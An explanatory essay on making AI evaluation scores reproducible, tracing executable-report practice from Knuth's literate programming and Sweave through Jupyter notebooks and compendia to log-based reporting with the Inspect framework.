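# Literate programming and executable reports for reproducible AI evaluation results

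## What an evaluation result is, and what it means to reproduce one

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring its answers. Developers, governments and academic researchers run evaluations to measure what a model can do (its capabilities) or how safely it behaves, and they usually summarize the outcome as one number, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. These numbers inform decisions about releasing and regulating models. Outsiders can't easily check them because many of the leading models are closed, which means that the owner keeps the model's numerical parameters, called weights, private and outsiders can only send prompts through an application programming interface (API). Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's weights and run them.

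Statisticians publish executable reports, documents whose tables and quoted figures come from code that runs again each time someone builds the document, so a reader can trace any number back to the data. This practice looks useful for AI evaluation, but whether evaluators can get the same benefit depends on what an evaluation result includes and what counts as reproducing one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Yet in early 2026 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only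 beginning to emerge".

### One score, from question to percentage

A benchmark is an evaluation that many people run to compare models. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, is one of the simpler ones, and the research group Epoch AI uses it as a worked example in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

The evaluator needs a harness, the software that sends questions to the model, records the answers and scores them. The harness puts each question into a template before sending it. Epoch AI compared four code libraries and found four different templates. Only two ask the model to think step by step, and only some include a system message, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". The default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the last. The makers of lm-eval, one of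 the four, designed it for reproducible evaluation and described it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, but a shared tool standardizes the template only for the people who use it.

The choice of template and temperature may not matter much on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI varied both for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so that range is about a dozen questions, and runs with identical settings varied about as much.

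Once a request leaves the evaluator's machine, the score also depends on the company hosting the model. Several companies may host the same open weights, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host changed the score for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers off before the length they advertised. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three levels of effort scored the same. Some requests fail outright, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried up to three times and then marked the question wrong, but for its regular public results it normally resolves the errors first. The format of the request also affects the score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API format and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations.

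Agents add two more layers: the scaffold and the computer the agent works on. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, and the scaffold is the code that supplies the tools and keeps the steps going. Epoch AI reports that swapping the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Setting up the computers is hard enough that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested two of its models.

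Scoring comes next. For GPQA Diamond, a short pattern-matching program usually extracts the chosen letter from the answer, and a poorly written pattern will miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. When a program can't judge whether an answer is correct, evaluators often use a second model as the grader, and the choice of that model can also change the score. Evaluators then combine the grades. Suppose the model tries a question four times, gets it right once and gives the same wrong answer the other three times. Its score for that question is 0.25 under the mean over attempts, 1 under a rule that counts any success in four attempts (pass@4), and 0 under a majority vote.

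An evaluation result reaches the public as a line such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) traced that score to accuracy on the advanced-math part of MATH-500, one of a family of benchmarks that share the MATH name, as collected by the firm Artificial Analysis. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their database, 96.5% lack at least one of the few settings they treat as the minimum for rerunning the test. Temperature is missing from 93.9%. Some of the missing settings may be in technical reports that the database does not cover, but a reader who starts from the published scores will mostly not find them.

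The cost shows when two scores disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It suspected the settings but could not say which, since the people who run benchmarks often leave out the prompt and the temperature. (In its later review of the benchmark, the group found that developers' scores do match independent runs.)

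### Two official definitions

People who check a score talk about reproducing or replicating it. Some fields treat the two words as synonyms, while others distinguish them in opposite ways.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code", under the same conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question, "each of which has obtained its own data".

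The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result counts as reproduced when a different team obtains it, over multiple trials, with "the same measurement procedure, the same measuring system" and the same operating conditions. It counts as replicated when a different team obtains it with a different measuring system. For computational work, reproducing a result means using the original author's artifacts, such as code and data, and replicating it means building new ones from scratch. ACM used the two terms the other way round from 2016 until it swapped them in 2020.

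The swap removed the obvious contradiction, but the National Academies and the ACM still distinguish replication from reproduction differently. The National Academies' test is whether the data are new, so a chemist who repeats a measurement in the same laboratory has attempted a replication. The ACM's test is whether the set-up is different, so a second team that takes new measurements with the same equipment has reproduced the result. This difference hardly matters for an ordinary program, because running the same code on the same data gives the same output and involves no new measurement. It matters when the program calls a model that may answer the same prompt differently each time.

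In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Models had changed and the published code was often incomplete, so their work did not fit the ACM's definition of reproduction. They judged that it did not qualify as replication either, so they used the two words interchangeably. Other researchers use their own definitions. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) treats variation within one model as a matter of replicability and variation between models as a matter of robustness. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), "reproducibility" means agreement between answers to reworded versions of a question. GPT-5's answers agreed more across rewordings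 (0.962 on a scale from 0 to 1) than across repeats of the identical prompt (0.932), which neither official definition of reproducibility would lead anyone to expect.

### Four ways to check a score

Plainer verbs avoid the dispute. They differ in how much of the original work the checker keeps.

| Act | What the checker keeps | What the checker makes anew | Does it need the evaluated model? |
|---|---|---|---|
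| Re-render | Stored scores, analysis code | Averages, tables, figures | No |
| Re-score | Stored answers | Grades, and all that follows from them | No |
| Re-query | Tasks, prompts, settings, harness | Answers, and all that follows from them | Yes |
| Replicate | The claim | Tasks, code or methods | Yes, if the claim is about that model |

Suppose a laboratory publishes a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond along with its log, the stored record of every prompt, answer, setting and score. Re-rendering adds up the stored scores again and shows whether they come to 77%. Re-scoring grades the stored answers again and would reveal a pattern-matcher that missed correct letters. Re-querying sends the 198 questions to the model again. A replication might use 200 new questions to test whether the claim that the model is good at science still holds.

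Re-scoring only requires running code if the grader is a program, but if the grader is a model, it requires calling that model again, and the model may be closed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, also used models as graders, scenario generators, analysts and simulated users. Scripts generate every number in the paper from stored results. The paper treats those results as the reference for reproducing its numbers, and the protocol and code as the reference for running the study on new models.

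A successful re-render can leave much of an evaluation unchecked. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit that ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered, then tested that ranking. The full ranking did not hold up. Four more results depended on undocumented choices, including the timeout after which a slow model counted as unavailable and the rule for handling prompts measured in more than one round. Such choices can change a headline result even when every model answer stays the same. Re-rendering with the original code would have produced the original headline result every time, so a checker has to read the code and try other choices to find the problem.

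### Whether a re-query reproduces a result or gathers new data

Re-querying is the hardest act to classify using the official vocabularies. The tasks and code are the same, but the answers are new and could count as either the output of a computation or data.

What an evaluation result is, and what it means to reproduce one, depend on the model's role in the study. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes two roles for a model in psychology research. The model can be a tool that codes interviews or rates texts the researcher wants to learn about, or it can be what the researcher is studying.

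Suppose a historian uses a model to sort 10,000 letters by mood. The letters are the input data, and the model is an instrument used in one step of the analysis. Running the same letters through the same model again is reproduction in the National Academies' sense, because it repeats the analysis on the same data. If the model is no longer available, another competent instrument ought to give about the same readings. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) compares this to human annotation, where replicating a study doesn't require hiring the original research assistants.

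In an evaluation, the model is the object of study, and the questions, harness and grader are the instrument. Sending the questions to the model again produces a second set of measurements of it. The National Academies call comparing two such sets, each from its own study, a test of replicability. Under the ACM's wording, the same act is a reproduction if a different team does it with the same measuring system and operating conditions. Someone checking a result can change the instrument but must test the same model.

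The National Academies' reading seems better for evaluations, and some recent work follows it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) restricts exact reproduction to archived observations and calls new ones statistical replications. The National Academies also ask researchers to share the output of any nondeterministic step that nobody can repeat exactly. Once an evaluator has stored the model's answers, anyone can use them as input data to reproduce the score.

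*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) shows that different acts of reproduction can give different results within one study. The test was a chess variant in which one piece is secretly royal and the model states how likely each enemy piece is to be the royal one. An earlier study had found Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite badly overconfident at this. Independent programs that shared no scoring code recovered every reported quantity, which amounts to a re-score. In what Joshi calls a fresh-data replication, new games under the original set-up showed the weakness again, with the model's error exceeding that of uniform guessing by 0.053. But in a same-day comparison under the same model name, a rebuilt set-up shrank this gap by 0.043, nearly the size of the effect itself. Six parts of the set-up changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate which one caused the shift.

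It is also unclear what the "same object" is. Joshi writes that a model's name "addresses a service, not an artefact". Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a closed service may combine the language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts that outsiders cannot separate from it. A score can then be accurate for the service but be weak evidence about the model inside it. Someone who re-queries a closed model is therefore checking a claim about the service, and needs the whole service to have stayed the same.

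Re-rendering and re-querying call for different standards of agreement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes identical output, a score within a set tolerance, and an average within a declared interval, and recommends that researchers name the standard before the run. A re-render should produce identical output, while an average within a declared interval is the natural standard for re-querying a model that samples its answers.

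### The argument for transfer

The case for executable evaluation reports goes roughly like this. Readers can check a statistician's report because they can rebuild it and get the same numbers. An evaluation report also consists of text, code and data. So if evaluators publish in the same form, outsiders will be able to check capability and safety scores, right back to the model's answers. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

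1. The report contains everything that produced the number. This covers the template, the settings, the scaffold, the grader and the treatment of failed requests, as well as the analysis code.
2. The same model can still be called. A name that still works is enough only if the same system answers to it.
3. Repeated runs agree closely enough to compare, so that a checker can tell a wrong score from ordinary variation.
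4. A re-run is affordable for someone other than the original evaluator.
5. Publishing the materials does no harm and does not spoil the test. A test is spoiled if later models train on its questions and score higher than they would on unseen ones.
6. Obtaining the same number supports the claim made from it. The claim is usually broader than the number: that a model is good at science, say, or safe to release.

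Re-rendering and re-scoring don't require a live model unless the grader is itself a model. Without a live model, the premises about access, agreement between runs and the price of a re-run don't apply. Re-querying depends on all six premises.

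## Literate programming and executable reports in statistics

Executable reports grew out of an idea about how to write computer programs. In *Literate Programming* (1984), Donald Knuth proposed writing programs for a human reader first, with each piece of code next to the paragraph that explains it. Programmers usually arrange code in the order the computer needs and put the explanations in comments or a separate manual.

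In Knuth's system, WEB, the programmer writes a single source file and runs two programs on it. WEAVE turns the file into a typeset document, and TANGLE turns it into a Pascal program. Since both come from one file, any change to the code also appears in the document.

Knuth's example is a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers. The source file consists of short numbered sections, each with some commentary and usually some code. An early section contains just two plain-English instructions, one to fill a table with primes and one to print it. Later sections give the Pascal code for each. Knuth explains the printing first because it is an easier place to start, although the program must find the primes before printing them. TANGLE replaces each English instruction with its code, which puts the code in the order Pascal requires. WEAVE keeps Knuth's order and adds cross-references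 and an index.

The woven document explains the program but does not contain its output. A reader has to run the tangled program to see the thousand primes. That suits software, but readers of a statistical report mostly want the estimates, tables and graphs that the program produces.

### From documented code to documented results

Rossini (2001), in *Literate Statistical Practice*, applied Knuth's literate programming to data analysis. Statisticians would document each step as they coded it, including steps later dropped from the final account. In 2002 Friedrich Leisch introduced Sweave, a tool for the statistical language R, which also ran the code during weaving. Gentleman, Rossini and Carey (2025) observe in *Contributions of Fritz Leisch to Vignettes and Reproducible Research* that Sweave extended literate programming from documenting code to documenting what the code did with a particular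 set of data.

Before Sweave, analysts normally finished the analysis and then wrote a report around the results, pasting in graphs and typing numbers. When the data changed, someone had to find and replace every affected number. A Sweave source file holds the code for each result instead of the result itself. Leisch (2002), in *Sweave, Part I*, demonstrates this with a short report on the heart and body weights of cats. The source file has these parts, in order:

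1. A chunk of R code loads the data and two add-on packages. Its options hide both the code and the output from the reader.
2. A paragraph of text describes the data. Where the number of cats should appear, Leisch has written `\Sexpr{nrow(cats)}`, an instruction to count the rows in the data table. Two similar expressions count the females and the males.
3. A chunk fits a regression that predicts heart weight from body weight and sex. The finished report shows both the code and its output.
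4. A chunk turns the regression's coefficients into a formatted table.
5. A chunk draws a scatter plot for each sex and saves it as an image.

Sweave runs the code from top to bottom and writes a new file with the results in place. The typesetting program LaTeX turns that file into the finished page, where the sentence reads "144 cats (47 female, 97 male)", with all three numbers computed from the data. If a researcher added ten female cats to the data and rebuilt the report, the sentence would read "154 cats (57 female, 97 male)", and the table and plot would also update. A companion command, Stangle, extracts the R code into its own file, as Knuth's TANGLE did for Pascal code.

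Rebuilding a report does not correct the text around the numbers. Leisch's text describes a regression of heart weight "by sex and gender", but the code uses body weight and sex. The error is harmless, and readers can spot it because the code is on the page.

Sweave also made it harder to leave broken examples in software manuals. *Tooling for Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2025) describes vignettes, the tutorials that come with R's add-on packages. Building a package runs the code in its vignettes, and the build fails if that code fails. The Bioconductor project, which distributes R software for genomics, requires at least one vignette in every package.

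### Notebooks, hidden state and saved results

Later tools kept Sweave's approach and made the documents easier to write. knitr lets authors write in Markdown, a plain-text format much simpler than LaTeX, and people call the combination R Markdown. Quarto, from the company Posit, does the same for several programming languages. These tools normally run the code from top to bottom when they build a document.

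A Jupyter notebook is a page of cells, some with text and some with code, connected to a program that keeps running in the background. The author can run any cell at any time, and its output appears below it and is saved in the file. Gentleman and colleagues report that far more people use notebooks than R's vignettes, and that notebooks are especially common in machine learning.

The background program keeps every variable in memory until the author restarts it, whatever the page shows. Programmers call this hidden state. Suppose one cell sets the pass mark for an exam at 50 and the next counts how many students passed. If the author runs both, then changes the mark to 60 and forgets to run them again, the page shows a pass mark of 60 above a count that used 50. If the author instead deletes the first cell, the count still works on the author's computer because the pass mark is still in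 memory, but it fails for anyone who opens the notebook afresh and runs it.

Authors run notebook cells many times. Jupyter counts the runs in a session and puts the latest number beside each cell. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, found one notebook where the count had reached 4,173, although no notebook in their collection had more than 987 code cells. Rerunning cells is a normal way to explore data and does not make a result wrong. But the notebook keeps only the latest version of each cell, so a reader can't see what the earlier runs left in memory.

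The simplest remedy is to restart the background program and run every cell in order before sharing the notebook. *Litrepl* (Mironov, 2025) offers a stricter check. It runs the code in a document and can report an error if a new result differs from the one already there.

Rerunning a whole report is inconvenient when one step takes hours, so R packages such as cacher and weaver save the results of slow steps and reuse them in later builds. Like notebook output, a saved result can go out of date if the data change and the tool doesn't detect the change. Readers also can't tell from a build that loads a saved result whether the code produces that result.

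### The article as advertising

The first reproducible documents addressed a problem that Matthias Schwab recalled from the mid-1980s, when researchers in Jon Claerbout's geophysics laboratory at Stanford struggled to reproduce their own computations a few months after finishing a project. *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning* (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992) proposed adding a button to every figure caption that would recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs.

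*Reproducible electronic documents*, by Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout, describes four standard commands that the laboratory adopted to delete a document's figures, recompute them, display them and clear away temporary files. Deleting the figures first is a good test, because a figure that reappears must have come from the code. The laboratory introduced the commands for readers but found that authors often gained the most. One sponsor report and three of Claerbout's textbooks contained a total of 483 result files, of which the laboratory classed 276 as easily reproducible, 21 as conditionally reproducible and 186 as non-reproducible.

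According to the Stanford University News Service in 1992, Claerbout also required the software to be in the public domain or under the author's control, so that copyright law wouldn't stop authors from giving readers the programs along with the text. An outside evaluator who writes a report on a closed AI model can't meet that condition, because the model belongs to someone else.

Buckheit and Donoho, in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), turned Claerbout's practice into a general principle. They wrote that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software environment and the full instructions that generated the figures. They released WaveLab, a free library with the code for every figure in their published articles on wavelets, a family of methods for analyzing signals. Readers could see which settings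 had produced a figure and try different ones.

In *Implementing the Compendium Concept with Sweave and DOCSTRIP* (2011), Lundholm produced two versions of a study from a single file. One is a short article on how library subscriptions to economics journals respond to the price per citation, and the other is a technical account that includes the code. Both take the headline estimate, −0.53, from the same calculation, so the number always matches.

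### A compendium, worked through

Robert Gentleman and Duncan Temple Lang called the complete package a compendium. It contains one or more documents that mix text and code, along with the data and extra software they need, so that someone can copy it to another computer and build it there. In *Reproducible Research*, Gentleman (2004) tried the idea on a well-known 1999 study by Golub and colleagues, who had used gene activity to distinguish two kinds of leukemia.

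The compendium starts with 38 samples. Its code raises very low measurements to 100, lowers very high ones to 16,000 and drops genes that vary little between samples. The text then reports how many genes remain, using a number computed during the build. Gentleman adds that the number should be 3,051, so readers will notice if their build gives a different one.

The code next picks the 50 genes that best separate the two kinds of leukemia. Of these, 47 match the 50 that Golub and colleagues reported, and Gentleman suspects that rounding or a similar small difference explains the other three. The original article left out the exact filtering rules and two later transformations of the data, so Gentleman had to find them elsewhere. If Golub and colleagues had published a compendium, its code would have included them.

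Gentleman's code mislabels a table that compares the predicted and actual kinds of leukemia for 34 test samples. The code puts the predictions in the rows but labels the rows "Obs", for observed, and the columns "Pred". The predictions are right for 32 samples, and the two wrong predictions are in opposite directions, so the correctly labeled table would have the same numbers. A reader who looks only at the table cannot detect the labeling error, but Gentleman also prints the code, where it is visible.

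In one slow step, Golub and colleagues had randomly shuffled the data 400 times to see how many genes would match a pattern by chance. Storing all the shuffled data would make the compendium about 400 times larger. An author could instead supply the random number generator and its starting value, which would keep the package small but make each reader repeat the work. Gentleman concluded that authors would have to weigh size against computing time case by case. An evaluator who stores an AI model's answers in a log faces a similar choice, except that readers may have no way to compute the answers again.

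### The Duke cancer studies

Swapped labels were a serious problem in cancer research at Duke University. In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues reported that gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results, but the published methods were too incomplete to follow. They worked backwards from the data and results to infer what the Duke team had done.

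In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009), Baggerly and Coombes reported several simple errors. Some lists of genes had shifted by one row, so each entry named the wrong gene. Elsewhere, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, which could lead to patients receiving drugs unlikely to help them. Duke was already using this line of research to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials. Potti and colleagues retracted the 2006 article in 2011.

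Peng reports that the reconstruction took more than 1,000 hours. Baggerly and Coombes matched the original results only by deliberately introducing errors of their own. Peng points out that a reproducible article would only have led them to the wrong answer sooner. That is true if they had only run the code, but they could also have read it. A shifted row or a reversed label is a mistake in a particular line, and reading that line should take much less time than inferring the mistake from the results.

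### Donoho's case for frictionless reproducibility

Access to code helps only if someone uses it, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. David Donoho, who had co-written the WaveLab paper, later described conditions under which people have both the means and a reason to do it. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, names three practices:

- **Data sharing:** researchers put their datasets online for anyone to download.
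- **Re-execution:** they share code in a form that lets others run exactly the same workflow.
- **Challenges:** they compete on a public dataset, with a fixed task, a scoring rule and a leaderboard.

Each practice has to be nearly effortless. Under the older standard, which Donoho calls in-principle reproducibility, authors shared some code and data, and readers had to piece together the rest from the article, which often left out steps. With frictionless reproducibility, a researcher who hears about a new result can download everything needed to reproduce it with a few clicks and start the experiment within minutes.

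Donoho argues that a field needs shared data, shared code and a common task. In clinical research that keeps patient data private, outsiders may have the code but no data to run it on. Contests such as the $1 million Netflix Prize did not require every team to share its code, so others could see the scores without being able to build on the methods. When researchers share data and code but have no common task, others can rerun the analysis but have no score to beat. A leaderboard gives them a reason to rerun it, because someone who wants to beat the current leader will often start by running the leader's code, which also checks the result.

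Machine learning is Donoho's leading example. Researchers routinely share datasets, code and trained models, and they compete on common benchmarks. They can limit a paper's claims to what a particular workflow does on a specified public dataset, by a specified measure and with specified public code. Anyone can confirm such a claim by running the code. Donoho describes the resulting literature as a transcript of code executions that is "simply, true".

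He also credits these practices with the field's rapid progress in vision, language and games, and suggests that other techniques could have done as well as deep learning under the same conditions. This is hard to test, because spending on computers and researchers grew enormously in the same years. The case that these practices let others check results is stronger, because checking requires only working public materials and people with a reason to run them, and many machine learning results had both.

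Closed models limit how much of a result outsiders can reproduce. Donoho complained that the big AI laboratories, apart from Meta, often shared neither data nor models, so outsiders often could not reproduce their work. Closed models restrict evaluations less, because the shared data (the test questions) and the challenge (the scoring rule and leaderboard) can stay public. Full re-execution is still impossible, because only the owner can run the model itself. Outsiders can see the test and the score but not the method that produced the score, as with the Netflix Prize.

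### How often shared code still runs

Donoho lists Jupyter among the tools for re-execution, but sharing a notebook does not guarantee that anyone else can run it. Samuel and Mietchen tested this on a large scale. In March 2023 they searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, for papers that mentioned both Jupyter notebooks and GitHub, a site for sharing code. They downloaded the notebooks and tried to run the ones written in Python automatically, in conditions as close to the original as possible.

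| Stage | Notebooks remaining | Share of all notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Found in 2,660 code repositories | 27,271 | 100% |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 83% |
| Entered the automatic re-run | 15,817 | 58% |
| Required software installed | 10,388 | 38% |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 | 4.4% |
| Gave results identical to the originals | 879 | 3.2% |

The final 3.2% is low partly because its denominator includes notebooks that nobody tried to run. Of the 10,388 notebooks whose software was installed, 8.5% gave identical results. Of the 1,203 that ran to the end, 73% did, so the main obstacle was getting a notebook to run. The process was also fully automatic, and a patient reader could have fixed some of the failures by hand.

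Most of the failures had mundane causes. Nearly 6,600 notebooks stopped when they could not load a piece of software, mainly because of missing dependencies (other packages that the code relies on). Another 1,249 could not find or open a file, which happens when authors leave out the data or write a file location that exists only on their own computer. A further 390 used an undefined variable, the error that a deleted cell would cause.

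Listing a notebook's dependencies may also help it give the same results. Only one of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results came with a standard list of required packages, whereas such lists were common among the 879 that gave identical results. When authors supplied no list, Samuel and Mietchen installed a standard bundle of packages, whose versions may have differed from the ones the authors used. Authors who list their dependencies may also be more careful in other ways, so the lists may not explain the whole difference. The safest lists pin each package by giving its exact version number.

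When Samuel and Mietchen first ran the study in 2021, on a smaller collection, 5.9% of the notebooks they tried to run gave identical results. In 2023 the share was 5.6%. To run their own code again, they had to deal with changed dependencies, compatibility errors and outdated functions.

Shared R code often fails to run. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, ran more than 9,000 R files from over 2,000 datasets in the Harvard Dataverse, a public research archive. On the first attempt, 74% of the files failed, and 56% still failed after automatic code cleaning. The study tested only whether the files ran without an error, which is easier than reproducing the published results.

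Pinning packages does not preserve the rest of the computer. Gentleman and colleagues note that documents can also stop working when the programming language changes, the tools that build them become obsolete, or they need particular hardware or a particular operating system. Mironov argues that a complete solution must cover the whole operating system. Containers come close to this. The author writes a file that specifies the operating system and every package, and a tool such as Docker builds an image from it. Anyone with the image can start the same environment.

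Containers would prevent many of the failures that Samuel and Mietchen found. For an AI evaluation, a container can preserve the harness and, if there is room, the weights of an open-weight model. But if the model is closed and runs on someone else's computers, the container can preserve only the code that sends the questions.

These tools also help only if researchers use them, and many have little reason to. Gentleman and colleagues know of no widespread use of executable documents for research papers. They see no real evidence that referees look at anything beyond the finished version, and few journals have a way to store the files used to produce it.

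### AI agents that re-run research code

AI agents can now do much of the tedious work of getting old code to run. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built CORE-Bench to measure how well agents do this, with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the results. At the hardest level, it must also work out which software to install and how to run the code.

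In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% using the company's Claude Code scaffold. The score rose to 95% after a manual check found errors in the automatic grading, and Kapoor declared the benchmark solved.

CORE-Bench uses papers whose results its designers could reproduce, so a high score is better evidence that an agent can set up working code than that it can repair broken code. But the benchmark's hardest level includes finding and installing the right packages, and missing packages were the most common reason notebooks failed in Samuel and Mietchen's study.

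## Writing an AI evaluation as an executable report

Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is that the report contains everything that produced the number. Published research on language models usually does not meet this condition. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only 5 of the 18 ran. Two of those five gave results that partly matched the published ones, and none matched fully.

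### Why the studies would not run

Thirty-five of the 85 papers came with no code or data, and another 15 left out too much for anyone to recover. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". The team listed what went wrong in the 18 promising studies, many of which had several problems.

| Problem | Studies affected (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or data | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting package versions | 6 |
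| Errors in the code, such as unassigned variables | 5 |
| OpenAI had withdrawn the model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not execute | 2 |
| No handling of errors during a run | 2 |
| An outside service had withdrawn its API | 1 |

Most of these are ordinary packaging faults, like the ones that stopped Samuel and Mietchen's notebooks from running. The team found only one cause specific to commercial language models: the owner can withdraw them. Of the 13 studies that never ran, ten had only ordinary faults. The other three depended on a withdrawn model, and two of those also had ordinary faults.

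Conference reviewers had not reliably caught the faults. Sixteen of the papers carried the ACM's "reusable" badge, which requires complete, documented and working materials. About a year later, the materials for eight of them did not meet that standard: four sets were incomplete, three did not work and one lacked adequate instructions. Most of the materials the team examined had not changed since the conferences. Changes in other software may have broken some that worked when the reviewers tried them, but such changes are less likely to explain missing files.

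Even when the code ran, it did not always reproduce the published results. Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times and got a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%, with a best run of 56%. For programs written in Go, the reported figure was 85.5% and the new interval was 50.1% to 54.5%.

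These gaps are much too large to be due to chance, but nobody can say what caused them. Pan and colleagues had not specified which version of GPT-4 they used, so the team had to pick one and also build the environment that runs the translated programs. Someone with the original translations could run them in the new environment. If about 80% still worked, the environment would be fine and the model would be the likely cause. If only half worked, the problem would be in the environment or the scoring.

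### Run once, then report from the log

An evaluator can avoid most of these faults by splitting the work in two. The harness calls the model once and writes a log. A separate executable report then opens the log, analyzes it and fills in the numbers, tables and charts. Anyone who builds the report needs the log and a few common packages, but not an API key, the model or the computers an agent worked on.

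Sweave users saved the results of slow steps, so the build didn't show where those results came from. Reports built from stored evaluation results have the same weakness, but evaluators of closed models have little choice because running the harness again may produce different answers.

The split helps more with some faults than with others. If the log is missing, the build fails immediately, so the author will probably notice before publishing. Version conflicts are less likely because the report needs far fewer packages than the harness. The report can also be built after the evaluated model is gone. But the build also succeeds when the harness code is missing or broken, so it doesn't reveal those faults. Anyone checking the results still needs that code to see how the questions reached the model and to send them again, so the author should package it with the report.

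Evaluators also have to decide which choices to make in the harness and which to leave to the report. If the harness records a failed request as a score of zero, nobody can later distinguish it from a wrong answer. Recording the error instead lets the report's code count the request as wrong or leave it out, and a reader can try both.

The rule for turning a model's outputs into a score can greatly affect the result. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored stored outputs from several benchmarks, changing only this rule, and the scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. On MLE-Bench, which is based on machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of passing and 13.3% under another. A report that computes its score from the log has the rule in its code, where readers can find it and change it.

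### Inspect and its logs

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suits this design well. Its creator, J.J. Allaire, founded RStudio, now Posit (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*), and has worked on Quarto, a system for writing executable reports (Allaire, 2024, *Case Study*). AISI released Inspect to the public in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research now build on it, and a companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

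An Inspect evaluation is a task made up of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers, which Inspect calls targets. The solver is the code that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer compares that answer with the target.

For GPQA Diamond, the solver puts the question and its four options into a template. If it shuffles the options, it also has to convert the model's letter back to the original option. Another solver might ask the model to reason step by step, then to criticize and improve its draft answer. For a hacking challenge, the solver gives the model a command line inside a container and prompts it for each next step. Since the solver is ordinary code, a reader can find the template and the scaffold in it.

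Inspect writes a log for every run, including failed ones. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the contents, of which these matter most to a checker:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the run started, succeeded or ended in an error |
| `eval` | The task, the model and the time of creation |
| `plan` | The solvers and the generation settings |
| `samples` | Each question with its input, answer, target and score |
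| `reductions` | Combined scores for questions that the model tried several times |
| `results` | The overall scores |
| `stats` | The number of tokens used |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to labels and notes, with the author and reason |

Re-rendering recomputes `results` from `samples`. Re-scoring uses the stored answers and targets, and Inspect does this with the `inspect score` command. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that a user can apply the original scorer or a different one. By default, the command writes a new file and keeps the old scores beside the new ones. An evaluator can also turn scoring off during the run and grade the answers later. For re-querying, another command extracts the settings from a log into a file that Inspect can use to run the evaluation again.

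The last step before the report is to turn the log into data frames, the tables that statistical code normally works on. UK AISI's *Analysis* describes tools that extract data frames for runs, questions, messages and events. A Quarto document or notebook can load these tables and compute everything else in the report.

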